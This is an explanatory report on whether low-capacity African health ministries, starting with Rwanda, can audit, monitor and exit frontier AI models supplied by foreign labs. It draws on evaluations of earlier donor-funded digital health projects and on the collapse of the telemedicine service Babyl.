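# Can low-capacity health ministries oversee frontier AI models supplied by foreign labs?

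## What are ministries getting from foreign AI labs, and what would it mean to oversee it?

Since January 2026, foreign AI companies and their donor partners have announced programmes to use frontier AI models in African public health care, beginning in Rwanda. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A lab is the company that trains the model and runs it for customers. Health ministries mostly receive these models through memoranda, donor programmes and free usage credits rather than the tenders they use to buy drugs or ambulances, but they remain responsible for patients' care. Can a ministry with few technical staff and little money of its own check such a model before clinics rely on it, monitor it during use, and leave the arrangement if it goes wrong?

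A lab that sincerely wants to help Rwandan patients can still retire the model version a clinic tool depends on, raise its prices, or supply a model that handles notes well in English but badly in Kinyarwanda. A ministry that cannot notice these problems or respond to them has to hope that someone at the lab will.

### From the nurse to the model and back

A frontier model runs on specialised computers in a data centre, often in another country, not on a clinic's own computers. The clinic's software sends text to the model and receives an answer through a connection called an API.

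Suppose a nurse at a rural health centre sees a child with a fever. She types the symptoms, temperature and planned treatment into the clinic's electronic medical record (EMR), the software that holds individual patients' records. The EMR passes some of those fields to a tool written by an integrator, the firm or non-profit that builds the software clinics use on top of a lab's model. The tool adds instructions, for example to check the plan against the national malaria guideline and to answer in two sentences. It then sends the fields and instructions through the API to computers run by the lab or by a cloud company that hosts the model. The model generates a reply using parameters (the billions of numbers fixed in training) that never leave those computers. When the reply comes back, a rule in the integrator's tool determines whether the nurse sees a warning or nothing, and she then decides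 what to do.

The ministry that allowed the tool into the clinic is not on that path, and neither is any donor that paid for it. They see the exchange only if somebody has arranged to send them a record of it.

Suppose the child needed a referral and no warning came up. The nurse may have left out a symptom, the integrator may have set its rule too strictly, the lab may have replaced the model the week before, or the internet connection may have dropped. These all look the same from the clinic. Telling them apart requires the nurse's entry, the integrator's instructions, the exact model version and the model's raw reply, and at least two organisations hold these records between them.

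One example in use is AI Consult, which Penda Health built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for its primary care clinics in Kenya. The tool alerts clinicians only when there might be an error. OpenAI, which supplied the model, reports that in a study of 39,849 visits across 15 clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than clinicians without it. ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026) describes a later randomised trial of a similar tool in 16 Kenyan facilities. Clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnostic notes and treatment plans, and independent reviewers found no sign that it harmed patients, but the rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not change significantly. Better notes and plans are worth having, but a ministry would also want to know whether a tool improves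 patients' health.

How clinicians use a model's reply matters as much as the reply itself. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a model worked inside the electronic medical record between July and September 2024. The physicians found invented content in 3.4% of encounters, mostly wrongly expanded acronyms or drug names, and management advice in line with local guidelines in 99%. But clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters, which a test of the model alone would not have shown.

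In Rwanda, the organisation proposing an AI health tool has also run the trial of it. PATH, a global health non-profit, has run a "silent" trial there, in which models answer health questions without their answers reaching patient care, partly to see how well they handle Kinyarwanda. In PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, its chief AI officer, Bilal Mateen, says the trial will help show the government the value of "the tool we're proposing to deploy". Testing before deployment is the right order, but a ministry that relies on the results is relying on its supplier's own evaluation.

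### What each side puts in

Horizon1000 is the programme aimed most directly at clinics. In *Horizon 1000* (2026), published on 20 January, OpenAI announces that it and the Gates Foundation are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, aiming to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028. Jerving (2026), in *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*, puts the sum at "up to" $50 million and lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the countries to follow Rwanda. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reports that the money covers two years and that more than 50 Rwandan clinics will test the tools.

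Divided evenly, $50 million comes to $50,000 a clinic. Some of that is OpenAI's own product, at whatever value OpenAI assigns it, and the partners have not said how much is cash and how much is technology.

Nation Media Group's *Gates, OpenAI to drive AI adoption by health clinics* (2026) reports that OpenAI provides the technology and expertise, while the Gates Foundation oversees implementation together with African governments. "Oversees" is a reporter's word and may not match any formal role, but if it is accurate, the programme's first overseer is one of its two sponsors.

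The plans also go well beyond showing a warning on a nurse's screen. Jerving reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Bill Gates described a patient who talks to an AI application before a clinic visit, arrives with a summary prepared for the doctor, and returns to the application afterwards with follow-up questions. A ministry would then be accountable for conversations with no clinician present.

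In late July 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a survey of Gates-funded projects from the Kigali newspaper The New Times, still described what Horizon1000 "plans to deploy". It did not give the number of clinics already using a tool, and no public count seems to have appeared since. Horizon1000 therefore offers little evidence yet of how oversight works in practice, but it is early enough for a ministry to set terms.

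Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the Government of Rwanda on 17 February 2026. An MOU is a written statement of intended cooperation, often without legal force. Anthropic's announcement lists three areas: support for the health ministry's goals on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths; Claude and the programming tool Claude Code for government developers, with training and API credits; and an education programme that began in 2025. Neither side has announced any payment by Rwanda.

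The health part is the least specific of the three. Elizabeth Kelly, who heads the Anthropic team responsible, told The New Times that AI "will be explored as a tool" for those disease goals, and that her staff and government teams would develop the applications together. The agreement sets no fixed numerical targets. Success will be measured against Rwanda's own development benchmarks, which respects the country's priorities but makes it hard to tell in 2029 whether the lab delivered what it promised.

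In May Anthropic and the Gates Foundation followed with a four-year, $200 million programme for health, education and economic mobility in several parts of the world. Dastin reports for Reuters that Anthropic's half consists of usage credits and its technical staff's time, while the foundation's half consists of grants, programme design and expertise. Usage credits resemble tied aid because recipients can spend them only on one supplier's service. Anthropic says that the largest part of the programme will go to health in low- and middle-income countries, and that it will build benchmarks and evaluation frameworks that governments can use to see how AI systems perform on health tasks. A ministry with no tests of its own should welcome these, but it should take into account that Anthropic will have helped to write tests of its own models.

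Some offers are smaller. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes a pilot of OpenEvidence, a tool that summarises medical research and cites its sources. The clinicians use it for free, grade its answers and flag where it falls short. So even in arrangements that look like gifts, the African side contributes clinics to test in, skilled clinicians' time and corrections, and perhaps data, depending on terms nobody has published.

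In September the Gates Foundation announced at least $1 billion for AI over two years. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that 40% of it, or roughly $400 million, will go to health, including drug and vaccine discovery.

The public accounts of these programmes describe no tender, unit price or signed supply contract between a health ministry and a frontier lab, though some African ministry may have bought access quietly, perhaps through a cloud reseller. Ministries do sign long agreements with technology companies. *M42 Enters Africa With 10-Year Health Systems Partnership* (2026), an announcement carried by Africa.com, describes an agreement with Botswana's Ministry of Health that covers digital health, genomics and the supply of medicines and equipment. But M42 is a health company that uses AI, not a frontier lab, and the announcement gives no price.

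### What the public documents leave out

How much control a ministry has would depend on what happens to patients' data, what the service costs once the credits run out, who is liable when advice does harm, and how the arrangement ends. OpenAI's announcement of Horizon1000, Anthropic's announcement of the MOU and the government's own statement all leave out these four matters. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, refers to "strong country ownership" and to using the technology safely, but does not say what the country would own.

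Slightly more is known about data handling. Officials told The New Times that the ICT ministry would coordinate deployment and that every application would comply with Rwanda's data protection policies. This commitment puts the tools under existing national rules, but it doesn't specify which data fields leave the country, how long the lab or the integrator keeps them, or whether anyone may train a model on them.

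The lack of information on price has drawn some comment. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that earlier technology projects in poor countries struggled once their initial funding ran down, and that AI brings continuing maintenance costs. (The article discloses that the Gates Foundation funds a series at Semafor, his publication.) If each consultation sends text to a model and the lab charges by the amount of text, the bill grows with every clinic that joins, and a ministry that has received only credits has never seen that bill.

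The MOU, or the project agreements that follow it, may deal with all four matters. But a parliamentarian in Kigali, or an official in Lilongwe wondering whether to ask for something similar, cannot find the terms in any of these announcements.

### The case for outside review

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, makes the fullest argument that this is a failure of governance in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?* (2026). He writes that no parliamentary body, multilateral process or civil-society disclosure rule applied when Rwanda signed the MOU, because none exists for commercial AI partnerships of this kind. Although the MOU is not binding, he argues, switching suppliers becomes harder as developers learn on Claude Code and health workflows are built around Claude. It is unclear who would then have standing to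 object if Anthropic retired a model, changed its prices or altered how it handles data.

He supports this with three comparisons. When drug companies run trials with health ministries, review boards protect the patients, who take no part in the negotiations. Foreign companies that enter government financial systems face disclosure and audit rules, however good their motives. And Huawei built around 70% of Africa's 4G network through commercial deals that some governments now find too expensive and too politically difficult to undo.

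Sofi also makes most of the opposing case. He calls Rwanda one of the most deliberate governments in East Africa on technology, and describes the deal as a calculated bet on attracting partners early. The record supports this view. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a month before the signing, Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, was already asking such partners for malaria tools for community health workers, better forecasts of medicine demand, and models trained on Rwanda's own data. She also mentioned talks with Anthropic about a health intelligence platform. Anthropic stresses training and "local autonomy", and Kelly told The New Times that the focus was on building public servants' capacity. Staff who can program with these tools are better placed to question a supplier. Janet Zhou, a Gates Foundation director, told Dastin that the May programme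 emphasised public goods partly because of governments' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty".

Sofi claims more than his evidence supports when he writes in March 2026, a month after the signing, that health ministry workflows "are being designed around Anthropic's model". Kelly was still speaking of uses to explore, so dependence of that sort was only a forecast, though it may be a good one. Sofi's comparison with drug trials also needs a qualification, because a trial of an AI tool on patients would ordinarily go before an ethics committee too. The gap in oversight comes after the trial, when the tool is in routine use.

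The replies do not close that gap. Rwanda chose carefully when it signed, but that doesn't establish whether anyone in the health ministry will know, in the second year, that the model has changed. Training public servants to use Claude is also different from training them to test it, though it may help.

Oversight involves two separate problems. The one Sofi raises is whether parliaments, regional bodies or citizens can examine a deal between a government and a lab. The other is whether the ministry itself can supervise what it has accepted. Outside review would help a weak ministry by forcing terms into the open before it commits, but the ministry would still have to run the tests and read the logs afterwards. In Rwanda, the ICT ministry is the lab's main counterpart, while the health ministry answers for the patients, so a health official who wants something from Anthropic may have to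 ask the ICT ministry to request it.

### Audit, monitoring and exit

Supervision by the ministry comes down to three abilities, and a ministry can have one without the others.

An audit is a structured test of a system and its supplier, done before adoption or at intervals afterwards. For the nurse's tool, it might mean running several hundred written cases through the exact version that clinics will get and having local physicians grade the replies. The cases would be in the languages and shorthand that nurses use. To cover the supplier, the audit would also check where the text goes, who can read it, and what the integrator's instructions contain. To do this, a ministry needs access to the tool, cases that the lab has not seen, and people who can judge the answers.

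Monitoring is the continuing observation of how a system behaves and what harm it does while in use. It is needed because an audit done in March cannot detect the effects of a model update in June. The Kenyan physicians who reviewed 1,469 records came close to monitoring, but they did a single retrospective review of three months of visits. A ministry would need a steady sample of exchanges from the integrator, a way for nurses to report bad advice, and someone assigned to read the reports.

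Exit means ending or replacing a supplier while care continues and the ministry keeps its data. The opposite is vendor lock-in, where changing supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even on worse terms. A contractual right to leave isn't enough. If the credits end on a Friday, clinics must be able to open on Monday with another model, an older tool or paper forms, and with patient records intact.

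Auditing, monitoring and being able to leave a supplier depend on one another. If a ministry finds a serious fault in an audit but cannot leave, it has little to bargain with, and without monitoring it won't know when to leave.

### What "low capacity" means

From here on, "low-capacity" describes a ministry that is short of technical staff, domestic budget, or legal powers to supervise its suppliers. These shortages vary in degree and don't always occur together. For example, a ministry may have good engineers but rely on a donor to pay their salaries, or have a strong data protection law but nobody to enforce it against a company in San Francisco.

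Rwanda does comparatively well on staff and organisation. Ingabire told the Davos audience that internet access reaches around 97% of the population. The country has opened a health intelligence centre in Kigali, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a September report on maternal care, describes electronic records that link community health workers, health centres and hospitals. Rwanda also has data protection rules that officials can cite to a supplier. Its funding is weaker. The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, meant to move AI projects beyond the pilot stage, depends on a Gates Foundation pledge of up to $7.5 million over three years, so the same donor funds both donated AI and part of the country's capacity to handle it.

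Those strengths are also why Rwanda came first. Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* attributes the choice to the country's record in digital health, its well-coordinated health system and its readiness to put AI into real use. Success in Rwanda would therefore be much weaker evidence about other ministries than failure would. If Rwanda's health ministry cannot audit, monitor or leave, a ministry with fewer engineers and patchier records very probably can't either.

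## What do evaluations of earlier donor-funded digital health projects show?

Horizon1000 has no results to evaluate yet, but foreign donors were paying for software in African clinics long before frontier models existed. Most of it was simple, such as text messages for pregnant women, forms on health workers' phones, and electronic patient records. People who work on such projects complain of "pilotitis", meaning small trials that never grow into services and stop when the first grant runs out. They are probably right, though the evidence is patchier than one would expect from how popular the term is.

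### Counting the pilots

A team led from the Africa office of the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to count the digital health tools used in sub-Saharan Africa between 2011 and 2021 (Karamagi, Muneene and colleagues, 2022, *eHealth or e-Chaos*). They gathered 983 entries: 466 from the Digital Health Atlas, a WHO register that developers fill in voluntarily; 284 from a 2015 WHO report; and 233 from research databases. They removed duplicates, entries from outside the period, entries with too little information, and some entries for other reasons. They then sorted the remaining 738 tools by purpose, user and stage of development.

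They report that 394 of the 738 tools, or 53%, were "established", meaning that the tool had run for at least two years and its owners planned to continue. This figure is an upper limit, because a tool with more than one purpose can appear more than once in the breakdown by stage, which has 1,005 entries for the 738 tools. Of those entries, 39% are established, 31% are pilots, and 25% have no stage listed. The definition of "established" also doesn't take funding into account, so a tool that has run on one donor's grants for six years qualifies if the donor plans to continue.

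Only three of the tools aimed at leadership and governance, while 603 aimed at delivering services. Ministries can also govern without software, so these counts may understate the means of oversight they had. Still, developers gave them almost no tools for supervising the hundreds used to deliver services.

Karamagi and colleagues found no reports of failure among early pilots, but hundreds of experiments in overstretched clinics cannot all have worked. The likely explanation is publication bias, where successes are published more often than failures. A successful pilot produces an article, an entry in the register and perhaps a second grant. When nurses stop using an app after eight months, its developers have little reason to write that up, and Karamagi and colleagues suggest that some fear how their funders would react. The 738 tools therefore overrepresent projects that survived. The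 true failure rate is probably higher than the sample implies, but nobody can calculate how much higher from records that leave out the failures.

### What outlives the money

The results of a second review look more encouraging. In *Sustainability of Donor-Funded Health-Related Programs Beyond the Funding Lifecycle in Africa*, Ilesanmi and Afolabi (2022) screened 4,876 articles about health programmes of all kinds and found nine that met their criteria. In seven of the nine, the programme had outlasted its donor funding.

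That 78% deserves little weight. The review included only programmes that somebody had evaluated after they began, so any that disappeared without an evaluation were not counted as failures. Researchers assessed two of the seven successes, a Zambian mentoring scheme and a South African food project, in the same year the projects ended. The most convincing success is a rural water project in Uganda, where researchers returned more than ten years later and found that one district had gone from 21 boreholes to 320, but boreholes, unlike digital systems, don't need software updates. Only one of the nine studies covered digital systems, which were American-funded health records and reporting in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe, and the review gives no date for their assessment.

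From March 2017 to March 2019, a project in Nigeria gave 62 clinics in Ondo State tablet computers with training videos and software for recording patients' data. It also supplied satellite links to the 37 clinics that had no 3G signal. Its planners assumed that funding would continue until 2021. Twelve months after the project closed, Akeju, Okusanya and colleagues read the clinic registers and collected 24 personal accounts from patients, staff, officials and community members for *Sustainability of the Effects and Impacts of Using Digital Technology* (2022). Four of the project's five gains had lasted, including staff confidence and better standards of care. The fifth, accurate and reliable data for making decisions, was lost once the satellite links ended.

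Twenty-four accounts are weak evidence for any claim about standards of care, and ten of them came from districts that never had the tablets. But the difference is what one would expect, since nurses kept what they had learned from the videos, while the data depended on a paid connection. A clinic tool built on a frontier model also needs a paid connection for every answer.

McCool, Dobson and colleagues (2020), in *Factors influencing the sustainability of digital health interventions in low-resource settings*, compared five projects from their own experience. Those in Kenya, India and New Zealand were still available. A family planning app had stopped in mainland Tanzania, but a revised version was running at scale in Zanzibar. The fifth project, in Samoa, was unavailable, and its case is the most relevant to a ministry.

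New Zealand paid for a text-message service to help Samoans stop smoking. In a small trial without randomisation, more people quit than before. The service matched Samoa's own health strategy, and the health ministry held a licence to run it, but two years later it was still not in use. McCool and colleagues attribute this to a restructuring at the ministry and to the service never becoming part of the tobacco control budget. They also acknowledge that their evaluation missed much of the work done by ministry staff whom the project did not pay. Such work includes finding out why scheduled messages have stopped going out, and a costing that omits it understates what a donated service costs.

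### Uganda's moratorium

By 2012 Uganda had so many digital health projects that they got in each other's way, and the health ministry tried to deal with the problem by refusing new ones. McCann (2012), a technologist at UNICEF Uganda, wrote in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* that one group might track medicine shortages in Moroto on Samsung phones while another did much the same in Gulu on BlackBerries, and that the two could probably not share their data. Nabukenya and Ashaba (2020), in *An Exploratory Study on the Evaluation of eHealth Interventions in Uganda*, cite a count in which about 23 of 36 mobile health projects from 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot phase.

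In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry issued a letter halting all new eHealth projects. Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, explains that projects could still go ahead with administrative approval, and that the halt was to last until the ministry had written full policy guidelines. Mukooyo, Lutwama and colleagues (2015), some of them ministry officials, write in *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda's eHealth environment* that the ministry wanted to make sure public and donor money brought the most benefit to the general population. According to Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017), in *Beyond pilotitis*, the ministry wanted projects that could last, followed its rules on data, and were interoperable, meaning able to exchange data with other systems. In practice, interoperability meant sending data to DHIS2, the open-source software Uganda had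 chosen for its national health statistics.

So the moratorium let only a few projects proceed. One was mTrac, which lets health workers report disease cases and medicine stocks by text message. It was in about 1,000 facilities by March 2012 and in every government facility in all 112 districts a year later. Huang and colleagues report that the share of facilities without first-line malaria drugs fell from 25% to 14% over 18 months. However, one of the researchers worked for UNICEF, which backed the project, and other changes during that period may have contributed to the fall.

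A reader of McCann's article had warned that a high barrier could shut out small innovators and leave the country "chained to bureaucratic giants". The history of mTrac partly supports this. Britain's aid department had proposed expanding it nationally in 2011, before the moratorium began, and international donors paid most of the $4.5 million start-up cost. The ministry took on some running costs, mainly internet connections and software maintenance, but did not pay for the text messages. The approval rule helped Uganda get a national service that fed the national database, but the ministry did not become its main funder.

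The guidelines took years to develop. In January 2015, 163 people met in Kampala to discuss what the organisers called "draft 0" of a framework. Participants wrote their top priorities on cards, and only two of the 132 cards concerned financial management. The *Uganda National eHealth Strategy 2017* came five years after the letter. When Nabukenya and Ashaba interviewed 22 people at 18 institutions in 2018, one interviewee said that evaluators had no comprehensive list of the systems in the health sector. An approval rule is hard to enforce without such a list. Nabukenya and Ashaba also found that organisations mostly checked whether their software functioned and rarely whether it improved health.

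In *The Uganda Health Information and Digital Health Strategic Plan 2020/21-2024/25* (2021), the health ministry reports that various actors had supported numerous digital projects since 2015, mostly outside the national system, and that it had not approved most of the duplicate systems. It blames weak legislation and notes that donors were spending more on health information than the government was.

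Uganda's government announced another halt to digital health pilots in 2023, according to *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023), a guest article on ICTworks. More than 50 innovations had been piloted in the country over the previous decade, many of them now redundant, and partners were still reluctant to connect their projects to national systems. The article expresses doubt that the new halt will do much, because the government has tried one before.

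The moratorium that Uganda's health ministry issued in 2012 changed what some large agencies built. That is encouraging for a low-capacity ministry, because a letter costs very little. Enforcing the moratorium for ten years would have required a register of systems, staff to review proposals and some penalty for ignoring the rule. The ministry would also have had to repeatedly turn down the donors who paid for most of the work. Things might have been worse without the moratorium, but it clearly did not remain an effective control.

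The country has since made more progress by taking over systems that donors built. On 31 March 2026 the ministry formally received the digital systems of a 15-year, American-funded programme that Makerere University ran. Kampala Post's *Ministry of Health Takes Over National Digital Health Systems from Makerere University* (2026) lists 16 platforms, including medical records and outbreak tracking. Musoke (2026) reports in *U.S-backed health systems transition to Ugandan control in major digital shift* that the investment was nearly $104 million and that the university's team had worked inside the ministry from early on. At the ceremony, Diana Atwine, the ministry's top civil servant, said she prayed the ministry would not lose the programme's skilled staff. Eight months later, it is too early to know whether the ministry will keep them.

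### Services that lasted

A handover in India has a longer record. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, developed two phone services in the state of Bihar: Kilkari, which plays weekly recorded health advice to new and expectant parents, and Mobile Academy, a training course for health workers. By the time the national government took over both in April 2019, Kilkari had reached 10 million subscribers and 206,000 health workers had completed the course. Chamberlain, Dutt and colleagues (2021) describe the project in *Ten lessons learnt*. Most of them were from BBC Media Action, but they are candid about what went wrong.

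The team running Kilkari first charged families about one US cent a week for its calls. Most of this went to the phone companies, and the rest did not cover marketing and running costs. Because the team tested this with three and a half years of donor funding left, it had time to switch to having the government pay for the calls. To fit the government's budget, Kilkari called families once a week instead of twice, and throughout the day instead of at the hours mothers preferred. It used simplified Hindi because it could not afford to serve every dialect. Kilkari was also exempted from telecoms rules on consent, and some families mistook the unexpected calls for spam.

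South Africa's MomConnect, which sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions, reached national scale in 2014. For *Multiple pathways to scaling up and sustainability*, Swartz, LeFevre and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 officials, donors, academics and technology suppliers about MomConnect and three other tools. The health minister had wanted the service and protected it when budgets were tight. A senior official lent it a full-time adviser and read weekly figures on registrations and complaints. But MomConnect depended on a group of donors. One policymaker called the original decision "gut feel", and the lack of evidence on costs and health effects made it harder to ask the Treasury for money.

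The same researchers describe CommCare, an app for community health workers that South Africa's health department approved partly because of donors' preferences. The department hoped that 57,000 workers would use it by early 2020. At the time of the interviews, the app had not been rolled out nationally, could not exchange data with DHIS2, and stored its data on the supplier's cloud in the United States. The funder did not know who would pay for it after the following September. Interviewees said that governments elsewhere, unlike South Africa's, had insisted on training their own staff to change the app without the supplier's help.

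Proof that a tool works seems to matter less to its survival than one would hope. MomConnect went national before anyone had shown that it improved health. India's government declined to adopt Mobile Kunji, a third BBC Media Action service with measured effects on health, partly because it would have had to print cards for a million workers and train them. The Samoan service also had promising results.

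Technical integration helped the big services. Kilkari needed no marketing because it enrolled mothers automatically from government pregnancy records. But tools can last without integration. Swartz and colleagues also studied two South African tools for reviewing the deaths of babies and children. Neither connects to DHIS2, yet both had been in use for many years with hardly any donor money. Clinicians built them, and they were cheap, ran on ordinary clinic computers, and gave doctors evidence they could use to ask for better equipment.

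The more consistent difference is that the tools that survived had people within the health system who wanted them and had the authority to look after them, and someone had agreed to pay their running costs. Samoa lacked a budget line, and CommCare lacked both a funding plan and close oversight from the department. This pattern comes from a handful of cases that researchers mostly chose because the tools had grown large, so it can't show how many well-supported projects failed. India and South Africa also have far more money and technical staff than most of the ministries that AI labs are now approaching.

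### What donors promised in 2018

Donors had already accepted much of this diagnosis in the Principles of Donor Alignment for Digital Health, which date from a summit in Berlin in October 2018. Under these principles, as Karamagi and colleagues summarise them, donors should fit their spending to each country's digital strategy, favour software that many countries can share, work out long-term costs and help to meet them, build each country's capacity to lead, and measure progress.

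None of these studies scores donors against the principles, so the evidence on whether donors kept to them is indirect. CommCare's selection in South Africa, at around the time the principles appeared, fits poorly with the principles on long-term costs and shared data. As part of the explanation, an American official told Swartz and colleagues that the South African government wanted an app that covered all conditions, but PEPFAR, the US programme paying for it, had money for HIV and had to account for it to Congress. A donor may sincerely agree to follow a country's strategy and still answer to a legislature that has voted money for something narrower. Uganda's complaint about uncoordinated partners also covers years after 2018, though it names no donor.

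MomConnect's funders, by contrast, shared the risk and tried to concentrate on a few services instead of what one of them called "going rogue" with separate ones. But they had begun doing so years before the principles existed, which suggests that a clear request from a minister may do more to align donors than a declaration.

### How far this carries over to frontier models

The lessons on funding apply almost unchanged to AI models. Each text message or API call costs money, and the supplier sets the price. In South Africa, officials told Swartz and colleagues that even letters from the health minister had not got them access to the phone companies, and a donor eventually negotiated cheaper messages. India's government did better because it could offer one company an enormous volume of calls. A small ministry negotiating with a lab abroad has less to offer, unless the lab values it as a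 showcase. The ministry should therefore ask for the price without credits before the pilot starts, while the lab still wants its agreement.

The lessons about ownership and integration also apply to AI tools. Each tool needs a named official who reads its figures every week, as MomConnect had, and a connection to the records that clinics already keep, so that nurses don't have to enter everything twice. India gave up on local dialects because serving them all cost too much. A model that handles many languages could make that cheaper, provided that somebody checks how well it handles each one.

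These evaluations are much less useful for a product that the supplier can change remotely. In India, BBC Media Action negotiated one-off payments for perpetual software licences that passed to the government at no extra cost. In Uganda, MUWRP (2026), a research programme that supports HIV care, reports donating the source code of a medical records system to the health ministry's digital programme. Both arrangements let a government keep running the version it has. A ministry that uses a frontier model through an API has no copy of it, so it cannot keep using a version after the lab retires it.

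Of these projects, CommCare is the most similar to a frontier model supplied by a foreign lab, because it is a subscription service that runs on a foreign company's computers. But CommCare's customers can edit the app's questions and decision rules themselves, whereas a clinic's integrator can edit only the instructions it sends to a frontier model. Frontier models are also harder to evaluate. Akeju and colleagues could return to Ondo State a year later and check what remained of a known set of videos and software, but the version of a frontier model used in a clinic may no longer be the one that was tested in the trial. The failures in these studies, such as dead satellite links and text messages that stopped arriving, were also fairly easy to notice. It would be harder to notice that a model gives worse advice in Kinyarwanda after an update, because it would still answer every question.

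## What happened in Rwanda when a foreign telemedicine company collapsed?

Rwanda has already lost one national health service run by a foreign technology company. Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, let people consult nurses and doctors by phone from 2016 to September 2023, closing when its parent company ran out of money. It had a ten-year agreement with the government, money from the Gates Foundation, and plans for AI triage (software that sorts patients by the urgency and type of care they need). That makes it the closest precedent for Rwanda's current agreements with AI labs.

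### A doctor on a basic phone

Babylon adapted its British service a good deal for Rwanda. According to Amref's *A digital health service in Rwanda enables patients in remote areas* (2019), the company shortened its name there because many Rwandans connected Babylon with the evil place in the Bible. Only about 10% of people had smartphones, so the company built the service on USSD, a system of text menus that works on any mobile phone without internet.

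A patient dialled *811#, registered with her national ID and chose her insurance scheme. The system checked her cover and took any fee through mobile money. A triage nurse then phoned her back and either passed her to a senior nurse or general practitioner, or sent her to a clinic if she needed a physical examination. If the clinician prescribed a drug or ordered a test, the patient received a code by text and took it to a partner pharmacy or laboratory, often inside a public health centre, where a Babyl agent helped her use it. This description comes partly from Telemedicine ABC's *Building Equitable, Nationwide Healthcare in Rwanda*, an account by former Babyl staff who now sell similar systems.

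Babyl used less AI than its publicity suggested. In a January 2018 press release, the company described a chatbot that would "take the power of a doctor's brain" and put it on a phone. A year later Amref reported that nurses in Rwanda were doing the job that software did in Britain. In 2021 Babylon was still promising to launch its AI in Rwanda, and INSEAD's *Harnessing AI for Healthcare in Rwanda*, an account of a business-school event that June, describes the company as only then adding AI triage in call centres and health centres. For most of Babyl's existence, therefore, patients dealt with people. We can learn little from its history about the risks of AI advice, but much more about the risks of depending on a supplier.

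Several parties paid for Babyl's services. By January 2018, Babyl had signed a memorandum with the health ministry and an agreement with the Rwanda Social Security Board (RSSB), the public insurer. Postelnicu's *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government* reports that, after the ten-year agreement of March 2020, Babyl said the community health insurance scheme, which RSSB manages, would pay for every appointment. That scheme covers more than 84% of Rwandans. The Gates Foundation contributed $2.2 million, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*, which summarises Forbes reporting. That is about 63 US cents for each of the 3.5 million consultations Babyl advertised. Insurers, patients and Babylon's investors must have covered most of the rest, unless other donors gave a lot more.

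The government's announcement of the agreement, the Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020), gives no price per consultation. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether the Rwandan service earned enough to survive without its parent, which became the important question in 2023.

Reports put the number of users at 2, 2.5 or 2.8 million, and much of the difference comes from when the figures were reported. The Rwanda Development Board gave a figure of over 2 million in March 2020. Babyl's website gives 2.5 million, which *Evaluating the digital health technology landscape in sub-Saharan Africa*, a medical review, dates to July 2023. But Telecare Aware, again following Forbes, says Babyl had reported 2.8 million by the end of 2022. Registrations don't normally fall, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had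 updated the round number on the website, and others copied it.

All three figures count registered users, many of whom never consulted anyone. About half of the 2 million had used the service by August 2020. Babyl's share of care, almost 10% of all outpatient consultations in 2022 and early 2023, is a better measure of what Rwanda stood to lose.

### What actors posing as patients found

That share comes from the best study of Babyl's quality. Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Matters*, had healthy Rwandans describe memorised symptoms to clinicians who didn't know the patients were actors. Phone and clinic care are often hard to compare because people who choose to phone may be less ill than people who travel to a clinic. The study avoids this problem because the same cases, and mostly the same actors, went to both.

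Between June 2022 and February 2023, the actors made 1,071 calls to Babyl and 1,461 visits to 81 randomly chosen health facilities. In one script, the patient had felt cold for a few days, with a headache and joint pain, and the correct response was to order a malaria test. In the other, the patient had a cough and some fever from a viral infection. Because this clears up without treatment, the researchers counted a visit as correct if the clinician ordered no unnecessary tests or drugs. Painkillers and other medicines that ease symptoms did not count against the clinician.

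For malaria, calls and clinic visits provided equally good care, and clinicians ordered the test in 93% of all visits. For the respiratory infection, Babyl's clinicians were correct almost 30 percentage points more often than those in clinics. The researchers call this an improvement of roughly 200%, which implies that about 15% of clinic visits and 45% of calls were correct, so most of these patients got something they didn't need even when treated by phone.

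Babyl's clinicians prescribed almost 15% fewer unnecessary drugs for malaria and 40% fewer for the respiratory infection, and ordered about 70% fewer unnecessary tests. Patients paid about 20% less out of pocket for malaria and 40% less for the infection, though the sums were small. Across all malaria visits, patients paid an average of 891 Rwandan francs, less than a US dollar. Babyl's patients also waited over an hour less. Their consultations were about 30% shorter, but clinicians asked more questions.

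The researchers also had actors ask for an antibiotic they didn't need in a randomly chosen quarter of visits. Asking in person raised the chance of getting it by 18 percentage points in the malaria case and 7 in the respiratory case, but asking by phone made no difference. Babyl's clinicians had more training than those in clinics, but the gap in quality remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Clinicians who worked in both settings said that by phone they felt less pressure to agree to such requests and found it easier to get information from patients.

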